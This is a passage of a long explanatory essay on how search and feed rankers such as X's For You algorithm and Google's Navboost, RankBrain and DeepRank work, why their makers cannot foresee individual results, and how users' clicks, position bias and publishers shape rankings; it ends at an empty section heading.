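The social network X says it has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its "For You" feed, like a search engine, chooses a few items from an enormous stock and puts them in order, though users don't type a query. X has published the code, which Google has never done. It released a rewritten version on 20 January 2026 and updated it on 15 May. In the accompanying description, X (2026) claims to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that somebody designed for a model, such as a count of links, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb written into the code.

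Most of the ranking depends on Phoenix, a model based on xAI's language model Grok. Phoenix uses a record of what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions on a new post. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking an author or reporting a post has a negative weight.

Many heuristics remain. X's own description lists twelve filters, which remove posts such as those that are too old or contain words the user has muted. One rule lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The claim about features is also slightly too strong. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026), a walkthrough of the May code, shows that the model sorts posts by age into hand-designed one-hour groups, up to 80 hours. X's later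 claim in the same description, that it does no manual feature engineering for the *relevance* of content, is easier to defend. The model learns what interests a user, while engineers decide which posts are eligible, how varied the feed should be and how much each kind of reaction counts.

For most of the year, outsiders could not see how much each reaction counted. PPC Land (2026) reported that the January release left out the weights, the training data and the trained model. In May X added a small trained model, but the software still loaded the weights as settings when it ran. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) had found the same gap in X's older code, released in September 2025. All 30 weights had a default value of 0.0, so anyone who ran the published formula would have given every post a score of zero.

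X published the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the August code also gives new authors a bonus, which is another heuristic, and includes the system that filters out problematic content.

A weight of 40 can easily determine which post comes first. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, and a 4% chance of liking a second post and a 0.5% chance of copying its link. If a like counts as 1 and a copied link as 40, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 and the second scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. If both reactions count as 1, the first post wins by 0.101 to 0.045. By setting these weights, people decide what counts as success, even in a system that relies so heavily on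 learning. X may have arrived at 40 through experiments, but its staff can change the number without retraining the model, so they are responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for a parameter inside Phoenix.

### Google's ranking in late 2026

It is hard to tell how far Google has moved in the same direction. The fullest accounts of its ranking come from Nayak in 2023 and from the two calls in early 2025, and both Nayak and Kim were helping to defend Google in an antitrust case. In 2023 Nayak emphasised how powerful the language models were and how little click data they needed, which suited Google's case. By 2025 the argument was about what Google should have to share with its competitors. Kim emphasised how much work had gone into the hand-crafted signals, and said repeatedly that a rival with Google's data could easily copy them. Both accounts may be true, but each man had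 a reason for his emphasis, so their descriptions of how the components work are more reliable than their impressions of how much of the ranking is learned.

As of early 2025, Google still combined its signals in a function that its engineers could largely read, although several of the most powerful signals came from neural networks that nobody could read in the same way. But Nayak also said that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models taking a larger role in retrieving, ranking and presenting results. He mentioned the computing time these models need as one constraint.

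Google has had almost two years since then to carry out that plan, and language models have improved a great deal. Google may still feed their outputs into a ranking function that its engineers understand, or the models may now determine some of the final order, in which case the answer Nayak gave Judge Mehta in 2023 is out of date.

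## Why can't the makers work out the results in advance?

Google's engineers can find out what their search engine returns for a query by typing it in, as Pandu Nayak did in his 2025 demonstration. But when they launch a new version, they cannot say what it will return for every query people will type.

One reason is that nobody has a list of those queries. Even if Google had tomorrow's roughly two billion new queries tonight, each of its 16,000 raters would have to look at 125,000 sets of results, which would take almost 35 hours at one second each.

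Another reason is that the index keeps changing. An engineer who tests a query in the morning can get different results in the afternoon, because the crawler has fetched a new page or a fresh copy of an old one. She could freeze the index to repeat her test exactly, but she would then be testing the engine on an outdated copy of the web.

These two causes would stop the makers of even the simplest engine from predicting its results. Suppose an engine listed matching pages in alphabetical order. Its makers would fully understand how it worked, but they still couldn't say which page would come first for tomorrow's queries, some of which will match pages that don't exist yet.

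The remaining causes are inside the engine. Its parts interact, and its learned components contain numbers that nobody chose for a reason. This makes it hard for a person to reason about the engine without running it, though a computer given the query and the index can work through all the interactions and numbers in a fraction of a second. Engineers have to reason this way all the time, because they must decide which changes are worth trying and which queries to try them on.

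### One weight and two queries

The toy engine from the first section multiplies a page's topicality, quality and clicks, and ranks page A first even though A has the lowest quality of the three pages. Suppose an engineer doubles the weight on quality to demote A. Doubling the weight on a logarithm is the same as squaring the number inside it, so a page's product is now topicality × quality² × clicks.

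| Query | Page | Topicality | Quality | Clicks | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she checked | A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 | 96 |
| | B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 160 |
| | C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 150 |
| One nobody checked | Expert page | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 72 |
| | General page | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 128 |

The change does what she wanted, and A falls from first place to last. But on another query, an expert's page had been narrowly ahead of a general one that barely covers the subject. The expert page has a low quality figure, perhaps because few people link to it, and it now scores well below the general one. The change raised every page's score, but a page's position depends on how its score compares with the others.

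A smaller increase in the weight on quality would not demote A and spare the expert page. With a weight of *w*, A's product is 24 × 2ʷ and B's is 10 × 4ʷ, so A stays ahead of B as long as 2ʷ is less than 2.4, or *w* is below about 1.26. In the other query, the expert page stays ahead of the general one only while 2ʷ is less than 2.25, or *w* is below about 1.17, so any weight that puts B above A also puts the general page above the expert one.

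This engine has three weights and no learned components, and the engineer could have worked all this out by hand if she had thought of the second query. Google's raters and live tests on users would catch many such losses before a launch, but only on the queries the tests happen to include.

### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

In the toy engine, the other two weights stayed the same, but when a program fits the weights to data, changing one thing can change all of them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, calls this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies to a model's inputs, the choice of training data, the settings of the learning program and nearly any other adjustment.

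This happens because the program fits the weights together, so the best value for one depends on how much the others already account for. Suppose links and clicks usually rise and fall together, and the program gives each a weight of 1. An ordinary page with 2 for links and 2 for clicks scores 4, and a new page with 3 for links and no clicks yet scores 3. If an engineer removes clicks from the model and fits it again, the program doubles the weight on links to compensate. The ordinary page and most pages like it still score 4, so the change may look harmless, but the new page now scores 6 and goes to the top.

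Correcting an error can also make the results worse. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that uses an input from another system, where the input has been slightly wrong for some time. The model will probably have learned to compensate for the error. For instance, if a quality signal underrates hospital websites, a model that uses the signal may learn to boost them. When the team that owns the signal corrects it, the model overrates hospital websites until somebody retrains it, even though both teams have done their jobs properly.

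Sometimes the first team doesn't know that the second one exists. The paper calls the second team's system an undeclared consumer, because it reads a model's output without any record of this. Engineers may also build a small model to correct a larger one for a slightly different task, then another to correct the small one. Eventually, any improvement to the original model can make the combined system worse, because the corrections were made for its old mistakes.

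*Hidden Technical Debt* is about machine learning systems in general and rests on its authors' experience rather than on experiments. But Google's ranking, which combines the outputs of several learned models, has the features they warn about. The word "everything" is an exaggeration if it means that every change has a large effect. When Google retrained six components on less user data, the average rater score hardly changed. The principle is more convincing if it means that engineers can't be sure, without checking, that any given result will stay the same.

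This also limits what Google gains from the hand-crafted signals that Hyung-Jin Kim praised. Even if an engineer can adjust one signal without disturbing the others, the pages still compete for the same ten places. In the toy engine, the expert page lost its place even though nothing else in the formula had changed.

### Turing's surprises

People argued about whether machines can surprise their makers long before search engines existed. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Some people have concluded from this that a machine can never do anything its programmer didn't expect.

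Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he worked out what to expect in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, then forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment. He thought that people who found this strange were assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake he considered common among philosophers and mathematicians. The engineer who doubled the weight on quality knew the whole formula, but she couldn't tell what the change would do to the expert page because she hadn't done the calculation.

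This reply doesn't refute Lovelace's remark, at least if we take the remark literally. She was writing about what people can order a machine to do, and people can give an order without knowing what will fulfil it. Google's engineers know how to order a computer to show whichever page scores highest. So they have a general intention, in the sense used earlier, but her remark implies nothing about particular ones.

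Running the machine ends surprises of Turing's kind, but only for the case that somebody runs. He also described a harder case, a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn to predict new answers by studying earlier ones. Website owners are in much the same position when they study Google's results to guess its ranking function, but Google's engineers have the program, as Turing had his. He could have predicted any of its answers by working through the instructions himself.

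Turing's remarks on machines that learn are closer to the designers' situation. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This fairly describes an engineer who trains a model like DeepRank. She can't follow the calculation, but she would confidently expect it not to rank a page about dolphins first for a query about mortgages.

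### Wiener and Samuel on whose intentions a machine has

Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener accepted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he argued that understanding what it was doing could take them as long as the machine took to do it, or far longer, and by then the harm might be done.

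This argument still applies to a system that anyone can run. An engineer can't run a query any faster than a user can, and the user sees the results just as soon. Wiener was more afraid of machines that act too fast to stop and whose actions can't be undone. That fits search less well, because Google can remove a bad result the next day, though removing it may not help someone whose employer has already read it.

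Wiener's main example was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. After ten to twenty hours of practice, it could beat Samuel, using tactics he had not foreseen and a weighting of the pieces' advantages that he had not chosen. Samuel explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not know how much each feature should count, or even whether it should count for or against a position.

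Samuel thought Wiener was badly wrong, and replied in the journal *Science* that September. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, includes the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, everything that comes out of it was put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", which the machine reaches by following the programmer's rules.

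Wiener and Samuel were largely addressing different questions. Wiener was concerned with what designers can foresee, and Samuel with where a machine's aims come from. Samuel can hardly have believed that a programmer foresees everything, since his own program had beaten him. His argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can run the machine in advance, because the aims would come from the programmer either way.

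Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are harder to accept. On his view, when an engine puts page A first, the apparent intention to do so derives from Google's general intention to return relevant pages. It does in the sense that the result follows from rules Google's engineers wrote for that purpose, but this can happen without any of them having intended the result, as with the employer whose machine sends out the contracts.

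His claim about what goes in is true only if the input includes a great deal that the programmer never saw. The checkers program's weights came from the games it played, and RankBrain's came from clicks and ratings, of which Google's engineers have looked at only a tiny fraction.

### Can only a simulation give the answer?

Turing attributed his surprises to haste, but some philosophers have asked whether there are systems whose behaviour nobody could work out in advance, however careful they were. In the best-known account, *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a system's large-scale behaviour *weakly emergent* if it follows from the rules for the system's small parts together with the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulation, that is, by applying the rules step by step.

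Bedau takes his examples from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of them are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A group of five cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out without running the game that it will be 1,000 cells away after 4,000 steps. Another group of five, the R pentomino, grows into a sprawling mess that throws off gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to run it.

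He insists that this has nothing to do with human limitations. A being who could calculate as fast as she liked would finish the simulation sooner, but she would still have to run it. But according to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, critics such as Jessica Wilson think the definition can only describe what we are able to know about a system, not what the system itself is like.

Under Bedau's definition, a search result is weakly emergent if it can be worked out, but only by running the engine. Google's ability to run the query is therefore consistent with the definition. However, some results can be predicted without running the engine. Anyone can predict that a search for a large bank's name will bring up the bank's home page, and in the toy engine, a line of algebra showed which of A and B comes first for every possible weight. The definition requires that no such shortcut exist. Nobody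 knows of one for a large neural network, but that doesn't prove there is none.

Bedau mentions a looser version in a footnote, for cases where a shortcut exists but takes far more steps than any human could grasp. This seems to describe a modern ranking function better. The strict version may suit the larger system of an engine, its users and publishers, all reacting to one another for months. That system is much more like the R pentomino than a single search is. Bedau's examples develop over time, and predicting them takes more work the further ahead one looks, whereas a single search is over almost as soon as it starts.

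### Too many steps to follow

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity by what a person knows, or could know, about a process (quoted in Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*). A process is *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and *essentially* opaque if, being the kind of creature she is, she could not know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, such as climate models, which run through more computations than any scientist could inspect.

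Claus Beisbart objects that it isn't clear which elements of the process are relevant. If we treat the scoring of all the pages for a query as one large step, a Google engineer knows about that step and its result, so the process isn't opaque to her. If we count each multiplication as a step, she doesn't know them all, but it is doubtful that she needs to. He then considers a clearer version by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on which a computation is opaque when people cannot check by hand that it is correct. They borrowed the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, whose proof required a computer to check more than a thousand cases.

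The toy engine passes this test easily, with nine numbers for three pages. A real search might involve thirty thousand numbers, and a person who checked one every ten seconds would need 83 hours. Most of the steps could be as simple as those in the toy, so an engine can be opaque in this sense without a neural network. In the blog Crooked Timber's (2026) version of Humphreys's idea, the person responsible has to be able to follow the steps soon enough to act on them. Given a fortnight, a team might trace one ranking through the parts that engineers wrote, but they could not finish before the user saw the page.

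Unlike Turing's surprises, opacity remains after somebody has run the query, because the results appear without the thirty thousand numbers behind them. An opaque process can still be easy to predict. An engineer who ran a query this morning can usually say what it will return this afternoon without knowing a single step. Humphreys's idea therefore explains why the makers cannot reach a result by reasoning through the steps, but it has more to do with whether they can explain the result afterwards, where other kinds of opacity also matter. Beisbart's definition reflects this, since he calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand *why* its outcomes arise.

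### Predicting quality without predicting the page

The makers of a search engine may not know which page will come first, but they can still have good reason to expect it to be useful. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says he can't predict the moves of the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster, because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and how well he plays. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city may not know which way her friend will turn at each junction but still be confident that they will reach the airport.

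Programmers can't always predict what their own programs will do. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) point out that the people who built Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, had to give up the ability to predict its individual moves. If they could always have predicted its next move, they could have played as well as it did.

Google's engineers make predictions of this sort about search. When the company first described RankBrain in public, in October 2015, its research scientist Greg Corrado said that turning it off would harm users as much as "forgetting to serve half the pages on Wikipedia" (*Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*, Claims Journal, 2015, reprinted from Bloomberg). Corrado could say roughly how much RankBrain helped overall without naming a single query.

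The comparison with chess is limited because a chess player can make up for a weak move with good play later, but a bad list of results is the whole outcome for the person who searched, and perhaps for somebody named in it. If 98% of the two billion new searches each day went well, 40 million would go badly. The engineers could have predicted that number fairly accurately, but not which searches they would be.

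Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves because it was better at chess than they were. But in search, human judgement sets the standard, and a rater who reads ten pages can often tell which one answers the question best. So if the engine works well, an experienced engineer who has the query and the pages in front of her should often be able to guess the top result.

According to Claims Journal, Google asked some of the engineers who worked on its search software to look over some pages and guess which one the engine would rank first. They were right 70% of the time, while RankBrain, Google's machine-learning system, was right 80% of the time. This suggests that even engineers who know how a search engine works can't reliably predict its results.

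This evidence is thin, because the article doesn't give the number of engineers or queries, or how many pages they had to choose from. A score of 70% is modest if they chose between two pages, where chance would give 50%, but remarkably good if they chose among ten, where chance would give 10%. If each side made only 100 guesses, a gap of ten points could easily be luck, whereas after 1,000 guesses it almost certainly wouldn't be. The engineers were also judging by eye. With the signals and some computing time, they could have got every answer right by running the engine.

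The result doesn't show that RankBrain was smarter than the average engineer, though Bloomberg presented it as a sign of that. A guess counted as correct if it matched the engine's choice, so an engineer who picked a better page than the engine did would have been marked wrong. RankBrain may also have been partly predicting itself. It was already the third most important signal in the ranking, according to another part of the Bloomberg report that Wei quotes in *RankBrain*, and the article leaves open whether the engine in the test was using it.

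Google ran the test before it had DeepRank or any of its later language models, so the engineers might score higher or lower today. The newer models' inner workings are harder to reason about, but the models are better at interpreting queries. As an engine's results get closer to what a sensible reader would choose, they become easier to guess for someone who has read the pages.

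## How do users and publishers change what the engine returns?

Users change the engine's results every day by clicking on pages, and publishers change them by putting new pages on the web. Most of these people aren't thinking about Google's ranking, though some publishers focus mostly on it.

In December 2016, Eric Lehman, a senior engineer who worked on ranking, told Google's search staff how much the engine depended on its users. He wrote on one slide, which Google later had to hand over in the antitrust case, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." According to his notes, Google did some basic checks on a document but judged it mainly by how people reacted to it. Each search used the reactions of past users and added new ones for future searches, so search kept working "by induction". He said this method failed, and made Google "look stupid", when a page was new, recently changed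 or rarely shown.

Lehman's notes call this picture "grossly simplified". After leaving Google, he explained it under oath in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023). He said computers couldn't read, so Google had people "read by proxy". It showed them some text, watched what they did and adopted their reactions as its own. One weakness was that people choose from the short previews on the results page, before reading any of the pages.

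### A table of other people's clicks

Navboost is the clearest example of the engine relying on users to judge pages. It raises the scores of pages that earlier users chose for the same query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) quotes Lehman's testimony that Navboost is "just a big table".

How much Navboost adjusts a page's score depends on how much click data it has. For a common query, it can move a page a long way. For a rare query, it may have only a few clicks, such as one on one result and two on another. Lehman pointed out that those clicks might have come from Americans when the current user is in Australia, and that nobody may have looked far enough down the page to see a better result. In such cases Navboost changes the scores only slightly.

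Users can change what a query means in practice. An internal newsletter from 2014, which the government's lawyer read out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, discussed the query "Norton Pub". On phones, the first and third most clicked results were about a pub in Rochester, New York. People outside Rochester probably wanted a different pub or the website of Norton, the publisher, which is what desktop users meant. Presumably nobody at Google had decided that "Norton Pub" meant a pub in Rochester. Navboost reduces this problem by keeping separate data for different places and for phones and desktops, but dividing the data more finely leaves fewer clicks in each part.

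Lehman's colleague Alexander Grushetsky wrote in a 2018 email that he was pretty sure Navboost did more to increase clicks than the rest of the ranking put together, and that engineers on other teams used to complain that it was "stealing wins". Lehman told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the claim about clicks was probably true but misleading, because the measurement was almost circular. Navboost promotes pages that people clicked on in the past, and people in an experiment then click on the pages it promoted. This mainly shows that people keep clicking on the same things. If a bad page attracts clicks, Navboost raises it and it attracts more, so Navboost scores better on this measure while making the results worse.

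### Where the engine's knowledge comes from

In a later talk to the team that stores the click logs, Lehman compared search to a potluck, where every guest brings a dish. Search runs on a huge mass of knowledge, according to his notes in Google's *Logging & Ranking*, but "it isn't something we create". Everyone who searches adds a little. If that is right, Google's engineers built the system, but its users supplied the knowledge it runs on.

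Pandu Nayak testified in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that newer models need less and less click data because they generalize so well from what they have. In 2017 Google cut Navboost's data from 18 months of clicks to 13 and found no meaningful change in quality. Nayak also stressed how much clicks leave out. They accumulate on old pages, so Google has to compensate for staleness, and they tend to get slightly worse when Google makes marginal improvements to the reliability of its results.

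Both men were trying to persuade their audiences. Lehman wrote in his notes that he wanted the logging team to keep the needs of ranking in mind. He gave another talk from this period, about Google's "magic", mainly to persuade the people who design the results page not to clutter it, since a busy page makes clicks hard to interpret. He told the court that he couldn't "just browbeat them", so he tried to inspire them. Nayak, as Google's witness, had reason to play clicks down, while the government had the opposite incentive. Its trial slides, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, quote an internal view that more data, even noisy data, is always better.

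The best evidence on the trend is an email that Lehman sent to Google's search leaders in December 2018. BERT, the language model behind DeepRank, had just outperformed everything that dozens of engineers had built over about a decade to pick out short answers to questions. Lehman drew the "startling conclusion" that learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback. The email supports Nayak, and it was not written for a judge, since the lawsuit had not yet begun. But in a later talk to the logging team, Lehman still listed RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank as systems that rely on logs. Google probably needed fewer clicks per system than before but still used a great many.

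An engine that needs fewer clicks still depends on outsiders. MUM, the larger model that followed BERT, learned from web text, most of it written by people, and used no user data. This shocked Lehman, who had expected machines to need data on people's behavior to learn language. As models like MUM take over, the engine depends more on the people who write and less on the people who search. Lehman guessed that clicks would keep a smaller role in showing what is popular. A model can identify a hundred pages as being about toothpaste, but it may not be able to identify which toothpaste people buy.

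### Why the top result gets the clicks

Clicks are hard to learn from partly because of position bias, the tendency of users to click higher results because they are higher. A simple model splits a click into two steps. The user has to see the result, and then has to judge it relevant:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(judged relevant)

Suppose 80% of users see the top result and 40% see a lower one. Half of those who see the top result would judge it relevant, and 70% of those who see the lower one would judge that relevant.

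| Order | Page | P(seen) | P(judged relevant) | P(click) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse page on top | Worse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| | Better | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Better page on top | Better | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| | Worse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

An engine that ranks by raw clicks will keep whichever page it first put on top. If that is the worse page, its click rate is 0.40, compared with 0.28 for the better page below it. Even if everyone who saw the lower page judged it relevant, it would only tie at 0.40.

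The engine can correct for position by dividing each page's clicks by its chance of being seen. This gives 0.40/0.8 = 0.5 for the worse page and 0.28/0.4 = 0.7 for the better one, which puts them in the right order. The engine needs to know how often people see each position, which it can estimate by swapping two results at random for a small share of users, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel proposed in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017). In the table, the worse page gets 0.40 on top and 0.20 below. Since the page is the same, people must see the top position twice as often.

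In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Thorsten Joachims and his colleagues at Cornell University had already tested the bias on people. They asked students to answer ten questions using Google while a camera tracked their eyes. Some students saw Google's normal results. Others, without knowing it, saw the top two results swapped or the first ten in reverse order. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more, and they still favoured the top position when the researchers had swapped the two. Quality also affected their clicks. With the list reversed, they clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80, and the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03.

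The simple model can't fully explain this. If people see the first two results equally often, P(seen) is the same for both, so position must also affect how relevant a page seems. The students apparently trusted Google to have put the best page first. Dividing by P(seen) doesn't remove the effect of that trust, because the trust makes the first page seem more relevant without changing how often people see it.

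Google has run into position bias itself. In a 2025 call, notes of which were published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Nayak described an early signal that compared how often users clicked on a link with how often Google had shown it. For "currency conversion", the first result might be reasonable but no better than the second, yet the signal favoured it for being first and would have reinforced the existing order. The designers hadn't intended this, and when they noticed it, a Google engineer built a version that takes position into account.

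### Do early accidents decide what comes first?

If early clicks lead to more clicks, a page's rank might be due to luck. Nobody can rerun the web to check, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something similar with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split into eight "worlds", each with the same songs and starting from zero downloads. They also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

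The researchers roughly measured each song's quality by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. In the eight worlds, popular songs became more popular than they were among those visitors, and different songs came first in different worlds. "Lockdown", by 52metro, was 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another, as Duncan Watts recounted in the *New York Times* in 2007. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them in a grid, and search engines also show ordered lists.

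Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let a market develop and then inverted the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. Many of the false rankings came true, but the very best songs climbed back over time.

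Search is probably less arbitrary than this. Someone who wants to know whether a friend can collect her prescription can tell whether a page answers the question, whereas liking a song is largely a matter of taste. Google also has rater scores and other signals that don't depend on earlier clicks. But for many queries, several pages would do about equally well, like the middling songs, and their order may depend on which one users happened to find first.

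Two studies of the web as a whole reached opposite conclusions about how much search engines favour pages that are already popular. Cho and Roy, in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* (2004), tracked links to pages on 154 websites for seven months. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start received about 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% received almost none. The paper also compares two imaginary webs, one where people find pages by following links at random and one where they use only a search engine that ranks pages by popularity. A good new page took about 66 times as long to become popular when people used only the search engine.

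The figures on links don't show that search engines were the cause, because well-known pages would attract more new links even if people found them through friends or newspapers. The factor of 66 comes from an extreme case in which everyone relies on search and the engine ranks pages only by popularity.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues looked at traffic instead in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias* (2006). They assumed that a site's traffic grows as a power of the number of links to it:

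traffic ∝ linksᵞ

If people only followed links, γ would be about 1, so a site with ten times as many links would get ten times as much traffic. If people only used search engines, and all searched for the same sorts of thing, the researchers calculated that γ would be about 1.8, and the same site would get 63 times as much. In data on thousands of real sites, γ was about 0.8, or roughly six times as much traffic, so popular sites were getting less than they would have from link-following alone.

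The researchers attribute this to the variety of people's searches. A famous site can't come first for a query about a village bakery if it doesn't mention the bakery, and most queries match only a small part of the web. The study is better evidence than Cho and Roy's on whether search concentrates attention overall, since it compares real traffic with a prediction for a web without search engines. But it is weak evidence about any one list of results. Search can spread traffic over many sites and still keep the wrong page on top for "currency conversion". The danger is probably greatest for broad queries, where hundreds of decent pages compete and the early leader collects the clicks and links.

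### Publishers who aim at the ranking

Unlike the people in these studies, the American blogger George Johnston was trying to change a ranking. In October 2003 he urged others to link to President George W. Bush's official biography using the words "miserable failure". Google's ranking takes account of link text, so by December the biography came first for that phrase, although the page didn't contain it. People called this a Google bomb. Bush's supporters retaliated, and pages about Jimmy Carter and Michael Moore soon appeared near the top as well.

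Johnston and his allies intended this particular result, whereas Google's engineers intended only that link text should count. Google said in 2005 that it didn't approve of the practice but was reluctant to change results by hand, and in January 2007 it introduced an algorithm to detect such campaigns. Two years later the White House, presumably just to tidy up its website, redirected the address of Bush's old biography to a page about the new president, Barack Obama, who then began to appear for "failure". Google said that it ran the detection program only occasionally, and ran it again.

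Content farms, which made money by showing advertisements to visitors from search engines, were a more serious problem. Demand Media, the best known of the companies behind them, used software to choose topics from what people were typing into search engines. According to Nayak's account in the U.S. Department of Justice notes, Google was returning useless pages because it relied partly on links to judge quality. Links were good evidence of quality when people linked to pages they liked, but they became less reliable once publishers could profit from creating links themselves.

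Google's engineers responded to publishers' content farms with new signals. In February 2011 the company launched a change, later known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries in the United States. Two senior engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told *Wired* that they began by asking outside testers questions about websites, such as whether they would be comfortable giving the site a credit card number. Google then looked for measurable features that separated the sites the testers trusted from the rest.

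Google both reacts to publishers and influences them. As more people searched on phones, it told website owners that pages designed for phones would rank higher in phone searches, which encouraged them to redesign their sites. It has also dropped signals that stopped working as the web changed. For years it avoided confirming that clicks affect ranking because it didn't want to encourage publishers to fake them, although Lehman testified that pretty much everybody knew. Publishers respond to whatever they believe will raise their ranking, so a signal that worked when the engineers tested it may work less well a year later, even if nobody changes the code.

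### A taste for machine-written text

Some learned rankers favor a feature that neither engineers nor publishers intended them to favor. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai, Zhou and colleagues had language models rewrite human-written passages while keeping the meaning. When both versions were available, rankers built on neural networks tended to place the rewritten version higher. Older methods that match words did not, and often placed the human version higher.

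*Perplexity Trap* (2025), by Wang, Dai and colleagues, offers an explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text has low perplexity because language models mostly pick likely words. Many modern rankers are adapted language models, and the researchers found that they score low-perplexity text as more relevant even when the meaning is the same. Estimating this effect and subtracting it from the scores reduced the bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), by Huang, Bi and colleagues, found that word-matching methods favour text that uses words in proportions closer to those in the queries, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

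These experiments used rankers that researchers can download, and Google's may behave differently. Google's RankEmbed is the same general kind of system, so the bias could well affect which pages it fetches, but page quality and other signals might then offset it. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that machines were writing about half of new articles on the web, but that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google. The estimate relies on software that detects machine-written text and sometimes gets it wrong. If the estimate is roughly right, machine-written articles rank in Google much less often than their share of new articles would suggest, though many of them may be poor pages that would rank badly whoever wrote them.

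If an engine had this bias, a publisher could raise her pages in the results by having a machine rephrase them, without adding any facts. She might do it only to save time. Her rivals would have a reason to copy her, and the results would drift towards a style that nobody at the search company had chosen.

### How much of a result comes from outside

In the toy engine from the first section, page A ranked above page B, with a product of 48 to B's 40. If users had clicked on A no more than on B, A's product would have been 32, and B would have ranked first. B's publisher could also have put it first by rewriting the page to raise its topicality from 5 to 7, for a product of 56. And the engineer could have put B first by giving quality a bit more weight.

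Users, a publisher and an engineer could each have changed the winner, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of A's position each of them caused. But they contribute in different ways. Publishers write the words and make the links, and users supply the clicks, so almost everything the engine measures comes from outside the company. The company decides which of these count, how much they count and how to correct for their faults. When a query is new, Navboost has no clicks for it, and users contribute only indirectly, through models trained on what they did with other queries. Most of the outside contribution then comes from people who wrote pages and linked to them.

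Few of these outsiders intend the result either. Someone who clicks on page A wants to read it, and probably doesn't know that her click also counts in its favor. The main exceptions are publishers, who often want a particular page to come first for a particular query. For many commercial searches, the owner of the top page and its rivals may be the only people who wanted a particular page to come first.

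## How well do the makers foresee the effects of their own changes?

Engineers can't work out how a change will affect every query, or how users will respond to it, so search companies try many changes on a small share of users first. An engineer usually proposes a change because she expects it to improve something, so the results of these trials are also evidence of how well engineers predict the effects of their changes.

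### Trying a change on some of the users

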